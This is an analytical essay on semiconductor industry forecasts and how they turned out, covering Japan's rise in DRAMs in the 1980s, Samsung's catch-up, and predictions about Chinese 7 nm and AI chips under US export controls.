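Between 1976 and 1980, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) organised a joint research project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the practice of putting very many components on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked together on manufacturing methods they would all need, then went back to competing on products. The Defense Science Board thought this combination was a major reason for Japan's success, because the companies did not each have to pay for the same basic research.

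Tanimitsu (谷光太郎, 2003), in *米国防省科学局レポート*, a Japanese research note on the US Defense Science Board's report, also credits the VLSI project with much, though not all, of Japan's success in the 1980s. Dataquest (1987), a market research company, observed that Japanese research projects generally came four to eight years before the products they led to. The timing fits, since that would put the VLSI project's products between 1980 and 1988, which covers the 64K, 256K and 1M generations.

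An analyst who watched research projects could therefore have anticipated Japan's rise several years before the sales figures changed. Tilton had already found that foreign technology was getting more expensive and that Japanese firms had less left to learn from it, which made more government support for research likely. But the existence of a project doesn't show that it will succeed. The 1987 National Academies panel also mentioned Japan's "fifth generation" computer project, which was meant to leapfrog the American computer industry but ended in the early 1990s without doing so.

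Japanese chipmakers also invested more steadily. The Defense Science Board found that every year from 1970 to 1985 they put a larger share of sales into plant and equipment than American firms that sold chips on the open market, about 35 percent compared with 20 percent. At those rates, a Japanese firm with $500 million in sales would invest $175 million a year and an American firm of the same size $100 million, while the smallest commercially viable line for 1-megabit chips cost well over $100 million. Japanese firms also spent about 13 percent of sales on research and development, compared with 10 percent for the Americans, and put more of it into work with a long-term payoff.

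The difference mattered most in bad years. Most American chipmakers sold little besides chips, so when demand collapsed they cut investment and laid off workers, and when it recovered they did not have enough factories. Langlois and Steinmueller describe this as a recurring pattern. NEC, Hitachi and the other Japanese chipmakers had large businesses outside chips that could support them through a slump, and many also had close ties to a bank. American managers could not wait as long for returns. The board calculated that an average American chipmaker's shares changed hands completely every six to nine months, so by the time a five-year project paid off, the shares would have turned over seven to ten times.

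Japanese factories also worked better. In the late 1970s an American company compared the reliability of DRAMs from the two countries, and the Japanese chips' reputation for quality affected sales from then on. In SemiWiki's *20 Questions with Wally Rhines*, the former Texas Instruments executive says that when the company sent its Japanese factories the same photomasks (the stencils that carry a chip's design) as its American ones, a much higher share of the Japanese factories' chips typically worked. The design and the owner were the same, so the difference must have come from how the Japanese plants ran the process.

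Japan's protected home market gave its firms a secure base, but it can't explain their success by itself, since Soviet chipmakers had one too. In Japan several companies competed for the same customers, and the biggest used up to a fifth of their own chips, which let them test new designs in-house. They also wanted to sell abroad, partly so that their own computer and television divisions would not dictate which chips they made. Langlois and Steinmueller contrast this with Europe, where governments encouraged mergers to create national champions that were too weak to compete with the Americans. They doubt that Japanese policy directly caused the industry's growth in the 1960s.

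### Predictions of lasting dominance

In 1986 Japanese companies passed American ones in worldwide chip sales on the open market, with slightly over 45 percent of sales against slightly under 45 percent. American companies still led by 50 percent to 39 if chips that companies made for their own use are included. The Defense Science Board considered the open market more important because the companies selling there supplied the military.

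The board's task force, led by Norman Augustine, heard more than 50 presentations over ten months. It concluded that, if current trends persisted, American forces would depend on foreign technology for critical capabilities within a decade. It warned that American chipmakers might "very soon" be competitive only in small specialty markets, and that designers of American weapons would have to choose in the 1990s between buying foreign chips and accepting second-best ones. The board also saw Japan's success in chips as a step towards dominating the world information industry.

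The board's argument depended on DRAMs, because it held that companies learned to make advanced chips by mass-producing memory. It therefore thought that production of microprocessors and other complex chips was very likely to follow DRAMs abroad. The board acknowledged that American firms were still ahead in microprocessors and probably in design, but thought this lead was shrinking. It had good evidence about conditions at the time, including a National Research Council study that put Japan ahead in seven of ten key technologies.

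In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, McCarten agreed with the board's warning about dependence on foreign electronics but opposed putting the Pentagon in charge of the response. The forecast was stated with more certainty as it spread. The board had attached the condition "if current trends persist", but Air Force Magazine's *The Uncertain Lifeline* left it out when it reported in 1988 that Japan would probably make the next generation of advanced chips.

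In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) blamed the American industry's structure, calling the independent chipmakers "too fragmented" to meet Japanese competition and urging them to consolidate. Japan had 48 percent of world semiconductor sales that year and the United States 43 percent, even counting chips that companies made for their own use. As late as the early 1990s, a National Academies report noted encouraging signs for American firms but still described Japan's global share as expanding.

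### What happened to Japan's lead

American companies regained first place in world chip sales in 1993, four years after the MIT commission's verdict. Japan's share fell from about half of the world market in the late 1980s to about a tenth by 2019. Its DRAM business declined even more. Elpida, the last large Japanese DRAM maker, filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it in 2013.

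Korean companies took much of the DRAM market from Japan, partly by investing through downturns as the Japanese had done. The 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan may have helped them. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Japan had promised to take steps to ease American chipmakers' difficulties. The economist Kenneth Flamm argued in 1996 that MITI then pressed some Japanese companies to limit investment in new capacity, even after demand had recovered. This would have weakened the steady investment that had won Japan its lead, and the resulting high prices would have made it easier for newcomers to profit.

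Korean competition explains why Japan lost the memory market, but not why American companies recovered. Success in memory no longer predicted success in the rest of the industry. Intel gave up DRAMs in 1985 to concentrate on microprocessors, and the spread of personal computers made it the world's largest chipmaker by the early 1990s. American companies led in the most profitable kind of chip despite having lost nearly all of the DRAM market, which the board had considered essential for leadership.

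Tanimitsu gives much of the credit for the recovery to Sematech, the research consortium that American chipmakers set up with Pentagon money on the board's recommendation. He reports that this was the accepted view among experts by 2003. That view may be right, but Sematech worked on manufacturing methods, while American companies did best in products that depended heavily on design. Langlois and Steinmueller emphasise demand instead. They argue that success came from a fit between a country's existing skills and the chips customers happened to want, so no industrial structure was best in all conditions.

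Sematech also makes the board's forecast harder to score, because the forecast was conditional on current trends, and the government and the industry acted to change them. If the warning helped cause the recovery, it was useful even though what it predicted did not happen. Other experts, however, predicted lasting Japanese dominance without that condition.

| Judgement | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
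| Japan about 2.5 years behind (Tilton, for 1953–68), if taken as a forecast | Ahead in 64K chips from 1981 | Lag far too long within about a decade |
| Japan ahead in 1M chips and early 4M designs (National Academies, 1987) | Most early 1M supply came from Japan | Right, at least for 1M |
| American firms soon confined to specialty chips if trends persist (Defense Science Board, 1987) | First in world sales again in 1993 | Wrong as usually retold; conditional as written |
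| American industry too fragmented to compete (MIT commission, 1989) | Recovered with many independent firms | Wrong |

Langlois and Steinmueller point out that Charles Ferguson, one of the strongest voices predicting American decline in the 1980s, had largely recanted by 1993. That same year, Tom Forester published a book whose predictions had mostly failed before it came out.

### What both misjudgements have in common

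The 1971 assumption that Japan would stay an imitator and the 1987 assumption that it would stay dominant both projected recent figures forward. In the early 1970s, the figures showed a steady lag and growing imports. In 1987, they showed Japan's share of open-market sales rising from 20 to 45 percent in 11 years and the American share falling from 60 to 45 percent. Extended in a straight line to 1996, the later trends would have given Japan about 68 percent of the market and the United States about 31 percent.

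The figures depended on conditions that could change. Japanese firms could catch up because they had licences, a closed home market and a government willing to organise research. Their lead then depended partly on cheap capital and a favourable exchange rate, and the Defense Science Board noted that the exchange rate had recently moved sharply against them. The wage gap that had once led American firms to move factories to Asia had also nearly closed. Yet the board treated Japan's advantage as lasting, because it thought the main cause was Japan's long-term strategy.

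Forecasters in both periods also judged a whole industry by its most important product at the time. Anyone who did this in the early 1960s would have overrated Japan, because its strength was in germanium transistors for radios. Japan lost its trade surplus in transistors when silicon replaced germanium, and 20 years later its strength in DRAMs helped it little in microprocessors. The 1987 National Academies panel noted that the Americans had lost almost all of their lead within five to ten years, which was a reason to doubt that any lead in chips would last much longer.

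## Korean memory chips: predictions and outcomes

In 1983, soon after Japanese companies had taken the lead in memory chips, Samsung announced that it would make them too. The South Korean group had grown up on food, textiles and trading, and also made televisions in large numbers. It had been in the chip business in a small way since 1974, when Lee Kun-hee, the founder's son, bought half of a failing company, Korea Semiconductor, with his own money. According to Martin's *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business*, Samsung's leaders had doubts about chips, and the founder, Lee Byung-chul, shared them at first. Park (2023), in *Why Must We Pursue Semiconductors?*, dates the founder's decision to enter the business in earnest to 8 February 1983. SEAJ Journal (2014), a Japanese trade publication that follows Lee's own book, gives 15 March for the declaration that Samsung would make DRAMs.

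### Ten years behind, or four, or 27

Samsung started work on a 64K chip in May 1983 and had a working one on 1 December. Park (2023) writes in *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* that this cut Korea's gap with the United States and Japan from more than ten years to about four. That drop overstates Samsung's technical progress because the two figures measure different things. Ten years was a rough estimate of how far behind Korean factories were in what they could make unaided, mostly simple chips for home appliances, while four years was the lag of a chip that Samsung built from a design it had bought.

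Asia Economy's *Samsung, Hyundai, Apple, Dyson... The Decisive 'Business Moments' in Corporate Growth* puts the technology gap at 27 years at the time of the 1974 purchase. Moon, in *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, writes that Samsung started in DRAMs 27 years after the United States. That can't be right, because it would mean the United States started in 1956, when nobody was selling DRAMs. The number probably comes from subtracting 1947, the year of the first transistor, from 1974. It gives the industry's age when Samsung bought into it, which is a poor guide to how long catching up would take.

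### The predictions of failure

The best-documented prediction of failure came from the Korea Development Institute, a public research institute then under the government's Economic Planning Board. In a confidential report from the early 1980s, the institute set three conditions for a semiconductor industry: a population of more than 100 million, a GNP of more than $10,000 a head, and a domestic market that bought more than half of the chips. In East Asia, only Japan qualified. Shin (2015) quotes the report in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, but takes the quotation from a 2002 study, so even this forecast comes second-hand.

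South Korea had about 41 million people in 1985, and in 1989, when it was already a major DRAM producer, it still exported about 90 percent of the semiconductors it made. At least two of the institute's three conditions were therefore unnecessary. Its economists seem to have listed what Japan had and assumed any country would need the same.

The other predictions of failure from 1983 are anecdotes. A Samsung manager told Shin in 2004 that a senior economic official had privately said the project would be Lee Byung-chul's first business failure. Park reports that unnamed critics predicted the business would last only three years. Kwon, who led Samsung's 64M project, recalled that the idea of Samsung making chips had seemed like nonsense (Lee and Lee, *DRAM Top Contributor Kwon Oh-hyun*).

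In the most famous anecdote, a Japanese corporate research institute supposedly published "Five Reasons Why Samsung Cannot Do Semiconductors". Asia Economy, a Korean newspaper, does not name the institute, and links the story to the 1974 purchase rather than the 1983 decision. Without the original, nobody can check what the institute predicted or by when. Samsung's managers also had a motive for remembering such doubts, because they make the company's later success more impressive.

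Forecasts made at the time were less gloomy. In 1972 an international working group on electronics predicted that Korea would become a producer of components (Kenney 1998, *Institutions and Knowledge*). In 1986, just after Korean chipmakers had lost heavily in a world slump, the market research firm Dataquest published *Korean Semiconductor Industry Analysis* (Tatsuno 1986). Tatsuno wrote that the companies had the licences, skills and staff but no market, and that their main problem was weak marketing in the West. He still expected them to design, make and sell their own products in the West during the next business cycle, and they did. He also noted that the business press was already describing Korea as a threat to the market leaders.

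The clearest datable misjudgements came later, when Korean companies had nearly caught up or already had. In 1992 the Korean analyst Park Dong-hyun (박동현) wrote in *日本 半導體는「午後 2時」인가* that Japan was ready to mass-produce 64M chips while other countries were struggling with 4M, and repeated the common view that only Japan could open the gigabit era. Samsung had a working 64M chip that year. In 1997 the Japanese commentator Keitaro Hasegawa wrote that only Japan and the United States were competing in semiconductors, and that Korea was still far from doing so. Tanimitsu quoted this and agreed, although Samsung had by then been the largest DRAM maker for about five years. Korean companies were weak in chips other than memory, so Hasegawa's view is easier to defend there, but he wrote about semiconductors in general.

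### Who refused and who sold

Tatsuno mentions reports that Japan had held back technology from Korea for fear of creating a competitor, but names no company that did so. *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned web history, recounts that Lee Byung-chul asked to see production lines in Japan and got polite refusals and marketing brochures, but this is also anecdotal. Any refusal was partial, since Korean electronics companies had more than 200 technology agreements with Japanese firms, and Toshiba licensed chip technology to the company Korea Electronics. Kenney cites a count of 48 Korean agreements on chip manufacturing, including 33 with American firms and 13 with Japanese ones.

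Samsung's first DRAM used a design from Micron, then a young American company, which licensed its 64K and 256K chips to Samsung in 1983. Accounts of the project usually say the manufacturing process came from Sharp of Japan, but Kenney says only that it came from a Japanese firm. Tatsuno lists a 1983 agreement with Sharp covering a 16K static memory and a 256K read-only memory, neither of which is a DRAM. Sharp's engineers may have taught Samsung manufacturing methods that it then applied to DRAMs, but Tatsuno's list doesn't show this.

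Samsung's Korean rivals also licensed foreign designs. Hyundai got a 64K design from Texas Instruments and a 256K design from Inmos, a company founded in Britain, while Gold Star, later LG, got its 64K design from the American company AMD. Japanese firms preferred to keep their technology, but the American firms were willing to sell, partly because Japanese competition was driving them out of DRAMs.

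Kenney reports that at the 1M generation, foreign firms were no longer willing to supply designs, so Korean companies had to develop their own. A forecaster who thought such refusals were effective would have expected the gap to stop closing at this point.

Patents did not keep Korean firms out of the memory chip market either. When a foreign company would not license its technology, they generally used it anyway and settled later if they lost in court. Kenney found that they were paying American companies royalties worth more than a tenth of the value of their chip production, and Japanese companies another 2 percent. Samsung alone paid Texas Instruments an estimated $300 million or more in 1995.

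### The lag, generation by generation

The table lists the first working chips separately from volume production. The Korean dates for 1M, and the later of the two dates for each of 4M and 16M, are from joint national projects in which Samsung took part. The leaders' dates for 1M and 4M are inferred from the lags reported in the sources.

| Generation | Leaders' first chips | Samsung's or Korea's first chips | Lag in first chips | Volume production |
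|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 | December 1983 | About 4 years | Leaders by 1981, Samsung in 1984 |
| 256K | Mid-1983 | 1984 or 1985 | 1 to 2 years | Leaders by late 1984, Samsung by July 1985 |
| 1M | 1986 | 1988 | 2 years | Leaders in early 1987, Samsung unclear |
| 4M | 1988 or 1989 | 1989 or 1990 | 1 year | Samsung from 1989 |
| 16M | 1989 | 1989 or 1991 | 0 to 2 years | Samsung first, in 1991 |
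| 64M | 1992 (Samsung) | 1992 | None | Samsung, IBM and Siemens by 1996 |

Sources disagree on several of these dates. Samsung (2012), a company history, calls Samsung's 256K chip the industry's first and in the next sentence names Intel, Fujitsu and NEC as producers. The history implies that the chip was ready in early 1984, while Asia Economy's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* gives 1985. *FAB / VOL. II* puts the 256K lag at about three years, which would be right only if the leaders had samples well before the Japanese companies showed theirs in Tokyo in 1983.

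The best source on the 4M chip is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), the government laboratory that managed the joint research. ETRI's *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower* dates the Korean chip to February 1989, a year after the American and Japanese ones. It also dates the prototypes of those chips to 1985, which would make the lag more than three years. Kenney dates the Korean chip to 1990 but also finds a one-year lag. The one-year figure probably compares finished designs, not first prototypes.

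Whether Samsung was the leader or a close follower at 16M depends on whether it is judged by mass production or by samples. Toshiba had a sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's ran much faster. But Samsung took only two years to get from development to mass production, while Japanese companies took three, so in 1991 it became the first company to mass-produce the chip.

Nearly all sources date Samsung's 64M chip to 1992, though ETRI's history gives both June 1992 and 1993. Yoshioka's *韓国半導体産業の技術発展* (2006) finds that Samsung caught up at 16M and led from 64M, but it cites Samsung's own history for this. Better evidence is a trade magazine's 1996 list of 16 DRAM suppliers, reprinted by Kenney, which shows only Samsung, IBM and Siemens producing 64M chips.

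Samsung's lag behind the leaders shrank from about four years in December 1983 to nothing by the middle of 1992, or by nearly half a year each year. The leaders had taken about 13 years to go from 64K to 64M chips, or 2.6 years for each of the five steps. Samsung took about eight and a half years, or 1.7 years a step, so it moved about one and a half times as fast.

A forecaster in 1983 who assumed that a four-year lag would persist would have predicted Samsung's 64M chip for 1996, four years too late, and one who assumed a ten-year lag would have predicted it for 2002, ten years too late. By 1988 a better forecast was possible. The lag had fallen from four years to two in a little over four years, and extending that decline in a straight line gives a lag of zero in about 1992.

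The lag did not shrink steadily, however. If the 256K dates are right, it did not shrink between 256K and 1M, and nobody would sell Korea a 1M design. That refusal may have delayed Korean companies by a year or so, but the dates are too rough to be sure.

Samsung's sales gave much less warning of its rise than its technology did. Judged by market share alone, it would have looked like a minor supplier until shortly before it took first place. Kim (1996) puts its share of the world memory market at about zero in 1984, 1.4 percent in 1986 and 5.6 percent in 1988. In 1993, when Samsung became the largest memory producer, its share was 10.2 percent.

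### How the gap closed

Samsung developed its early chips in both Korea and Santa Clara, California, where it opened a subsidiary in 1983. The subsidiary had a small pilot line where engineers defined products and removed faults from the process before sending designs to Korea for volume production. The American team also developed its own 256K chip. Kenney considers these Californian laboratories the most important source of knowledge for the Korean industry, because they let companies follow new developments and hire experienced people, including Korean-Americans. Such hiring led to lawsuits, including one in which AMD accused Hyundai of taking trade secrets along with a dozen AMD employees. Japanese engineers came too, and SEAJ Journal describes how companies in Korea and Taiwan paid highly for those who knew the recipes for running the machines.

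In 1989 Korean companies imported 97 percent of their chipmaking equipment and 90 percent of their materials. Much of the know-how for making DRAMs is built into this equipment, and the vendors' engineers came to Korea to install it and teach people to use it. No state embargo blocked these purchases, so companies that were refused a chip design could still get much of the technology.

Shin stresses that Samsung developed 4M and 16M chips at the same time, as Japanese companies had done with 16K and 64K chips in the late 1970s. Before then, the Japanese companies had kept matching the Americans' current chip only to find the next one already out. Samsung could start on the next generation early because everyone knew roughly what it would be, a chip with four times the capacity. Soviet designers, by contrast, waited for a finished Western product to copy, so their lag could not fall below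 the time it took to copy one.

The joint research began in October 1986. ETRI managed it for the government, and Samsung, Gold Star and Hyundai took part. Joo (주, 2019) describes it as a self-help measure by an industry that realised it needed its own technology to enter the world market. Japan's earlier project had brought researchers from different companies together on one process, while ETRI gave each company its own targets, scored its progress and let the companies compete. Kenney also credits the collaboration with the 1M chip, but by ETRI's account it started with 4M. ETRI says the work on 16M and 64M eventually involved 1,400 people. It is hard to separate the project's contribution from Samsung's, since ETRI and Samsung both claim credit for the same chips.

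Samsung spent far more on chip plants than its chip sales could support. Tatsuno estimates that it invested $283 million in 1984, against semiconductor revenue of $60 million, and $268 million in 1985, against $95 million. Samsung, Gold Star and Hyundai had together borrowed more than 90% of what they had invested since the start of 1983. Lee Sang-ryeol's *Complacency is the biggest enemy* reports that Samsung built its first memory factory in six months, when the usual minimum was 18, and used heaters to dry the concrete.

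Dataquest expected this spending to fall, and projected that Samsung would put $106 million into chip plants in 1987. Instead, Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAMs alone between 1988 and 1991, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese investor. Samsung was a chaebol, a diversified group controlled by one family, and could use money from its other businesses to cover the chip division's losses for as long as the family wished. Outside forecasters had to guess how long that would be.

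Samsung's managers also made two risky technical choices that turned out well. One was to move early from six-inch to eight-inch silicon wafers, which only IBM had used. An eight-inch line cost 1.4 times as much as a six-inch line but produced 1.8 times as much, which cut the investment per chip by 22 percent. Because Samsung bought early, during a slump, equipment makers gave it discounts that raised the saving to a third.

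The other choice was where to put the part of a memory cell that holds the electric charge, since dense chips no longer had room for it on a flat surface. Engineers could dig it into the silicon as a trench or stack it above. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, chose trenches, while Samsung and Hitachi chose stacks. Trenches lowered yields, and Toshiba and NEC had to change methods partway through development. Moon credits Lee Kun-hee with the decision, although Samsung's developers had disagreed about it. The leading companies were evenly split at the time, so an outsider could not have known that Samsung had picked the better method.

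American trade policy also helped. Korean companies began shipping 64K chips in the mid-1980s, when prices were collapsing and Japanese producers were accused of selling cheaply to drive rivals out. The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. The price of a 256K chip, which would normally have kept falling, rose slightly over the next three years. The higher prices gave Japanese companies an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion in extra profits, and also let Korean companies recover their earlier investment and keep competing. Forecasters assessing Samsung's prospects in 1983 could not have counted on the agreement.

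### The entrants that fell back

People study Samsung because it won, so its speed in closing the gap is weak evidence of how fast a typical latecomer would close it. The list of 16 DRAM suppliers in 1996 provides a partial check. Seven were Japanese, four were American, and the other five were latecomers from other countries. Inmos, a sixth latecomer, had DRAM technology to sell to Hyundai in 1984 but was no longer a supplier in 1996.

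| Latecomer | What happened in DRAMs |
|---|---|
| Samsung (Korea) | Largest producer from 1992 |
| Hyundai (Korea) | Nearly failed, survived as SK Hynix and became second largest |
| Gold Star, later LG (Korea) | Merged its chip business into Hyundai's at the end of the 1990s |
| Siemens (Germany) | Spun off its chip business, whose memory arm, Qimonda, went bankrupt in 2009 |
| Mosel Vitelic (Taiwan) | Gave up DRAMs in the 2000s |
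| Inmos (Britain) | Gone from the market by 1996 |

One of the six took the lead, and another, Hyundai, reached the top rank after a long crisis. Hyundai had an especially bad start, losing $345 million on a Californian chip factory that it closed in 1985. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, its chip business, by then merged with LG's, struggled for years and had no lasting owner until the SK group bought it in 2012.

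The true success rate was probably lower than one in six, because the list leaves out companies that gave up before selling many chips. Daewoo, another of Korea's big electronics groups, invested heavily in chips in the mid-1980s but never became an important chipmaker.

A sceptic who was certain in the early 1980s that none of the six would take the lead would have been right about five, for an average Brier score of 0.17. A forecaster who gave each a one-in-six chance would have scored 0.14, and one who was certain that all six would succeed would have scored 0.83. Doubting Samsung was therefore reasonable, even though the Korea Development Institute's reasons were poor. Six cases are too few for a reliable base rate, and three of them were Korean companies with the same government and similar suppliers and markets.

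The choice of product matters as much as the choice of company. In the 1990s the same Korean groups were among the world's largest television makers but stayed at the cheap end of the market. Samsung made its first flat tube for wide-screen sets under a Japanese licence, about five years after Japanese companies made theirs. Televisions sell on brand and design, and making them requires many good local suppliers, which Korea lacked. DRAMs from different makers, by contrast, are interchangeable, and the next generation is easy to predict.

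## Forecasts about Chinese chips under export controls that have come due

Samsung and its Korean rivals bought nearly all their equipment abroad, and no government stopped them. Chinese chipmakers also built their factories around foreign machines, but since 2019 the United States and its allies have withheld more and more of this equipment. The rules changed several times, so a forecast made under one set of rules may have come due under a stricter one.

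### The controls, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept these machines out since. In September 2020 Huawei lost access to Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. Both dates come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Also in September 2020, the Trump administration restricted exports to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

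In the broadest step, on 7 October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, limited Chinese designers' use of foreign factories, and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. *Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the rules also barred American engineers from helping Chinese chipmakers, even with tools that were not controlled. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own equipment controls in May and June 2023, and the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

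By early 2026 the Trump administration had loosened the controls by approving exports of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying American chips.

### The 7 nm chip in Huawei's phone

In January 2023, *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the restrictions would not stop China from reaching 7 nm, or even 5 nm, because immersion DUV machines could do both, though at a higher cost than EUV. Rhodium Group analysts also suggested in spring 2023 that Chinese firms could push DUV further, according to the group's *Thin Ice* (2024).

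They were soon proved right. In September 2023 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported that Huawei was selling a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chip, according to CSIS's *China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. It included a 5G modem, a technology that American controls had effectively taken away from Huawei.

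SMIC made its 7 nm chips by multipatterning. An immersion lithography machine cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so the factory splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. This takes more machine time, and every extra step can add defects. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a SemiAnalysis report, noted that TSMC had already used the same family of ASML machines to make more than 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, SMIC relied on machines of this kind that it had stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

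Extrapolating from SMIC's earlier nodes would also have given the right date. SMIC began commercial production at 28 nm in 2015 and at 14 nm in 2019. Another four-year gap would have put the next node in 2023, when volume production at 7 nm began. Two dates are weak evidence of a trend, but this extrapolation was as accurate as the experts' forecasts.

Analysts disagreed about how far behind the chip put China:

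| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Performance of Huawei's phone chip against Qualcomm's (Patel and colleagues) | 1–2 years |
| Teardowns of SMIC's chips (American Affairs) | 3 years |
| TechInsights' estimate for 2023 | 4 years |
| Volume production at 7 nm, SMIC against TSMC (Grunewald and Phenicie) | 5 years |

The shortest estimate compares finished phones, in which good design can make up for weaker manufacturing. Patel and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing a small processor core, designed by the British company Arm, that was in both Huawei's chip and a 2022 chip from the American company Qualcomm. Any difference in the core's speed or power use should have come mostly from manufacturing, and they found hardly any. However, Samsung had made Qualcomm's chip on a process with poor yield, which made it easier for SMIC to match.

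The five-year figure comes closest to the definition of lag used for the Soviet Union and Korea. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, date volume production at 7 nm to 2018 for TSMC, 2019 for Samsung, 2021 for Intel and 2023 for SMIC. Ezell (2024), in *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, also put China about five years behind in high-volume manufacturing. The three-year figure appears in American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* (2024), which says the teardowns "purport" to show it.

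### Yield, cost and the 5 nm forecast

The argument in 2023 then moved to whether SMIC could make the chips cheaply and in quantity. Some commentators said that only 10 percent of its 7 nm chips worked. Patel and colleagues called this nonsense, partly because the chips varied little from phone to phone, which suggested that SMIC was not using every chip that barely worked. They had also heard from contacts in China that the process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on comparable processes. They admitted that none of this was proof.

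Even if that figure was right, it implied a lower yield for AI chips than for phone chips. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. A phone chip has an area of about one square centimetre, and the largest AI processors have an area of about eight.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² chip | Yield, 8 cm² chip |
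|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (SMIC, as rumoured) | 87% | 33% |
| 0.07 (TSMC) | 93% | 57% |

In the model, SMIC's disadvantage is barely noticeable on a phone chip, but on a large AI processor TSMC gets 75 percent more working chips from each wafer. The model underestimates the yield of AI chips, because makers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip. Even so, the Huawei phone was much better evidence that SMIC could make a 7 nm chip than that it could make large AI processors economically.

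Patel and colleagues also estimated the cost of making 5 nm chips without EUV. They expected lithography, which was about 30 percent of the cost of the process, to cost 55 to 60 percent more, raising the total by 17 or 18 percent. They rounded this to 20 percent and added that lower yield would raise it further. Yield could easily matter more than the extra lithography. If SMIC's yield were half that of a factory with EUV, each working chip would cost 2.4 times as much instead of 1.2 times.

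One forecast was that Huawei and SMIC would have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions stayed as they were. In 2026 the AI Futures Project still listed 7 nm as China's most advanced node and reported that SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm. SMIC's newest process was denser than an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm, but TechInsights' *Can't forecast?* classed it as a third generation of 7 nm. The forecast was at least too early. However, the United States tightened the restrictions a month after the forecast was published and again in 2024, so nobody can tell whether SMIC would have met the date without those changes.

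### AI chips and their memory

The same report predicted that within two years several Chinese companies would be making AI chips as good as Nvidia's A100, "at significant volumes", on SMIC's 7 nm process. That forecast came due in September 2025.

Chinese companies had already shown they could design such chips. Huawei announced its Ascend 910 in 2019, and the start-up Biren announced its BR100 in 2022. Grunewald and Phenicie cite a test in which a Biren server answered 14,000 language queries a second, compared with 12,000 to 19,000 for servers with A100s, but the test used a language model that was tiny by later standards. Foreign factories made both chips until the October 2022 rules stopped them. The forecast was about whether SMIC could replace those factories.

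CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reported in 2026 that at least nine Chinese companies had each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. Alibaba had reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which are said to be comparable to the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with the export rules. The forecast looks broadly right, but it did not specify what volume would count as significant, and most of the performance claims come from the sellers.

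Huawei is the hardest to judge. CSIS names it among the nine companies, but that shows only that it had passed 10,000. Estimates of its output for 2025 or 2026 could differ tenfold and all be consistent with that.

Forecasting output is difficult partly because an analyst has to multiply several estimates: how many wafers SMIC gives to AI chips rather than phones, how many processors fit on a wafer, what share of them work, and how many go into each finished product. An error in any of these affects the total. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and that even if half the chips failed, this could support more than 10 million processors a year of the size of Nvidia's H100. The arithmetic is right, since 360,000 wafers a year with about 56 processors each, half of them working, makes about 10 million. But that is an upper limit that assumes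 the factory makes nothing else, and it is about 100 times what Alibaba had reportedly delivered.

The calculation also leaves out memory. An H100 carries five or six stacks of HBM, so 10 million chips would need 50 to 60 million stacks. In 2023 Patel and colleagues could reasonably treat memory as available, because no rule limited the equipment for making it. After the December 2024 ban, Chinese AI chipmakers had to rely on stockpiles, smuggling or Chinese-made HBM, and Ezell had found a few months earlier that Chinese firms still trailed in memory chips. A pre-ban forecast of Chinese AI chip output may therefore have been right about SMIC's processor output but too high for finished chips. Forecasts of Chinese HBM also need to distinguish samples from volume production.

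Market share can also mislead because it rises when imports fall. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Suppose they sell 500,000 chips in a year when China imports 1.5 million, which gives them a quarter of the market. If imports then fall to 500,000, their share doubles even if they sell no more chips than before. Both American controls and Beijing's campaign against foreign chips push imports down, so the projection could come true even if Chinese output grew slowly.

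### The RAND question archive

Most of these forecasts gave no probabilities, but those from the RAND Forecasting Initiative did. The research organisation RAND took over this public forecasting programme from two American universities and has since closed it. The programme published 409 questions, drew 3,433 forecasters, and combined their forecasts into one crowd probability for each possible answer. Its archive preserves the 298 questions it scored.

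In December 2020 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked what share of the 2021 revenue of the world's five largest makers of chipmaking tools would come from China. The crowd's final probabilities were as follows.

| Share of revenue from China | Crowd probability | Happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| 20–25% | 14% | No | 0.020 |
| 25–30% | 44% | Yes | 0.314 |
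| 30–35% | 29% | No | 0.084 |
| More than 35% | 8% | No | 0.006 |

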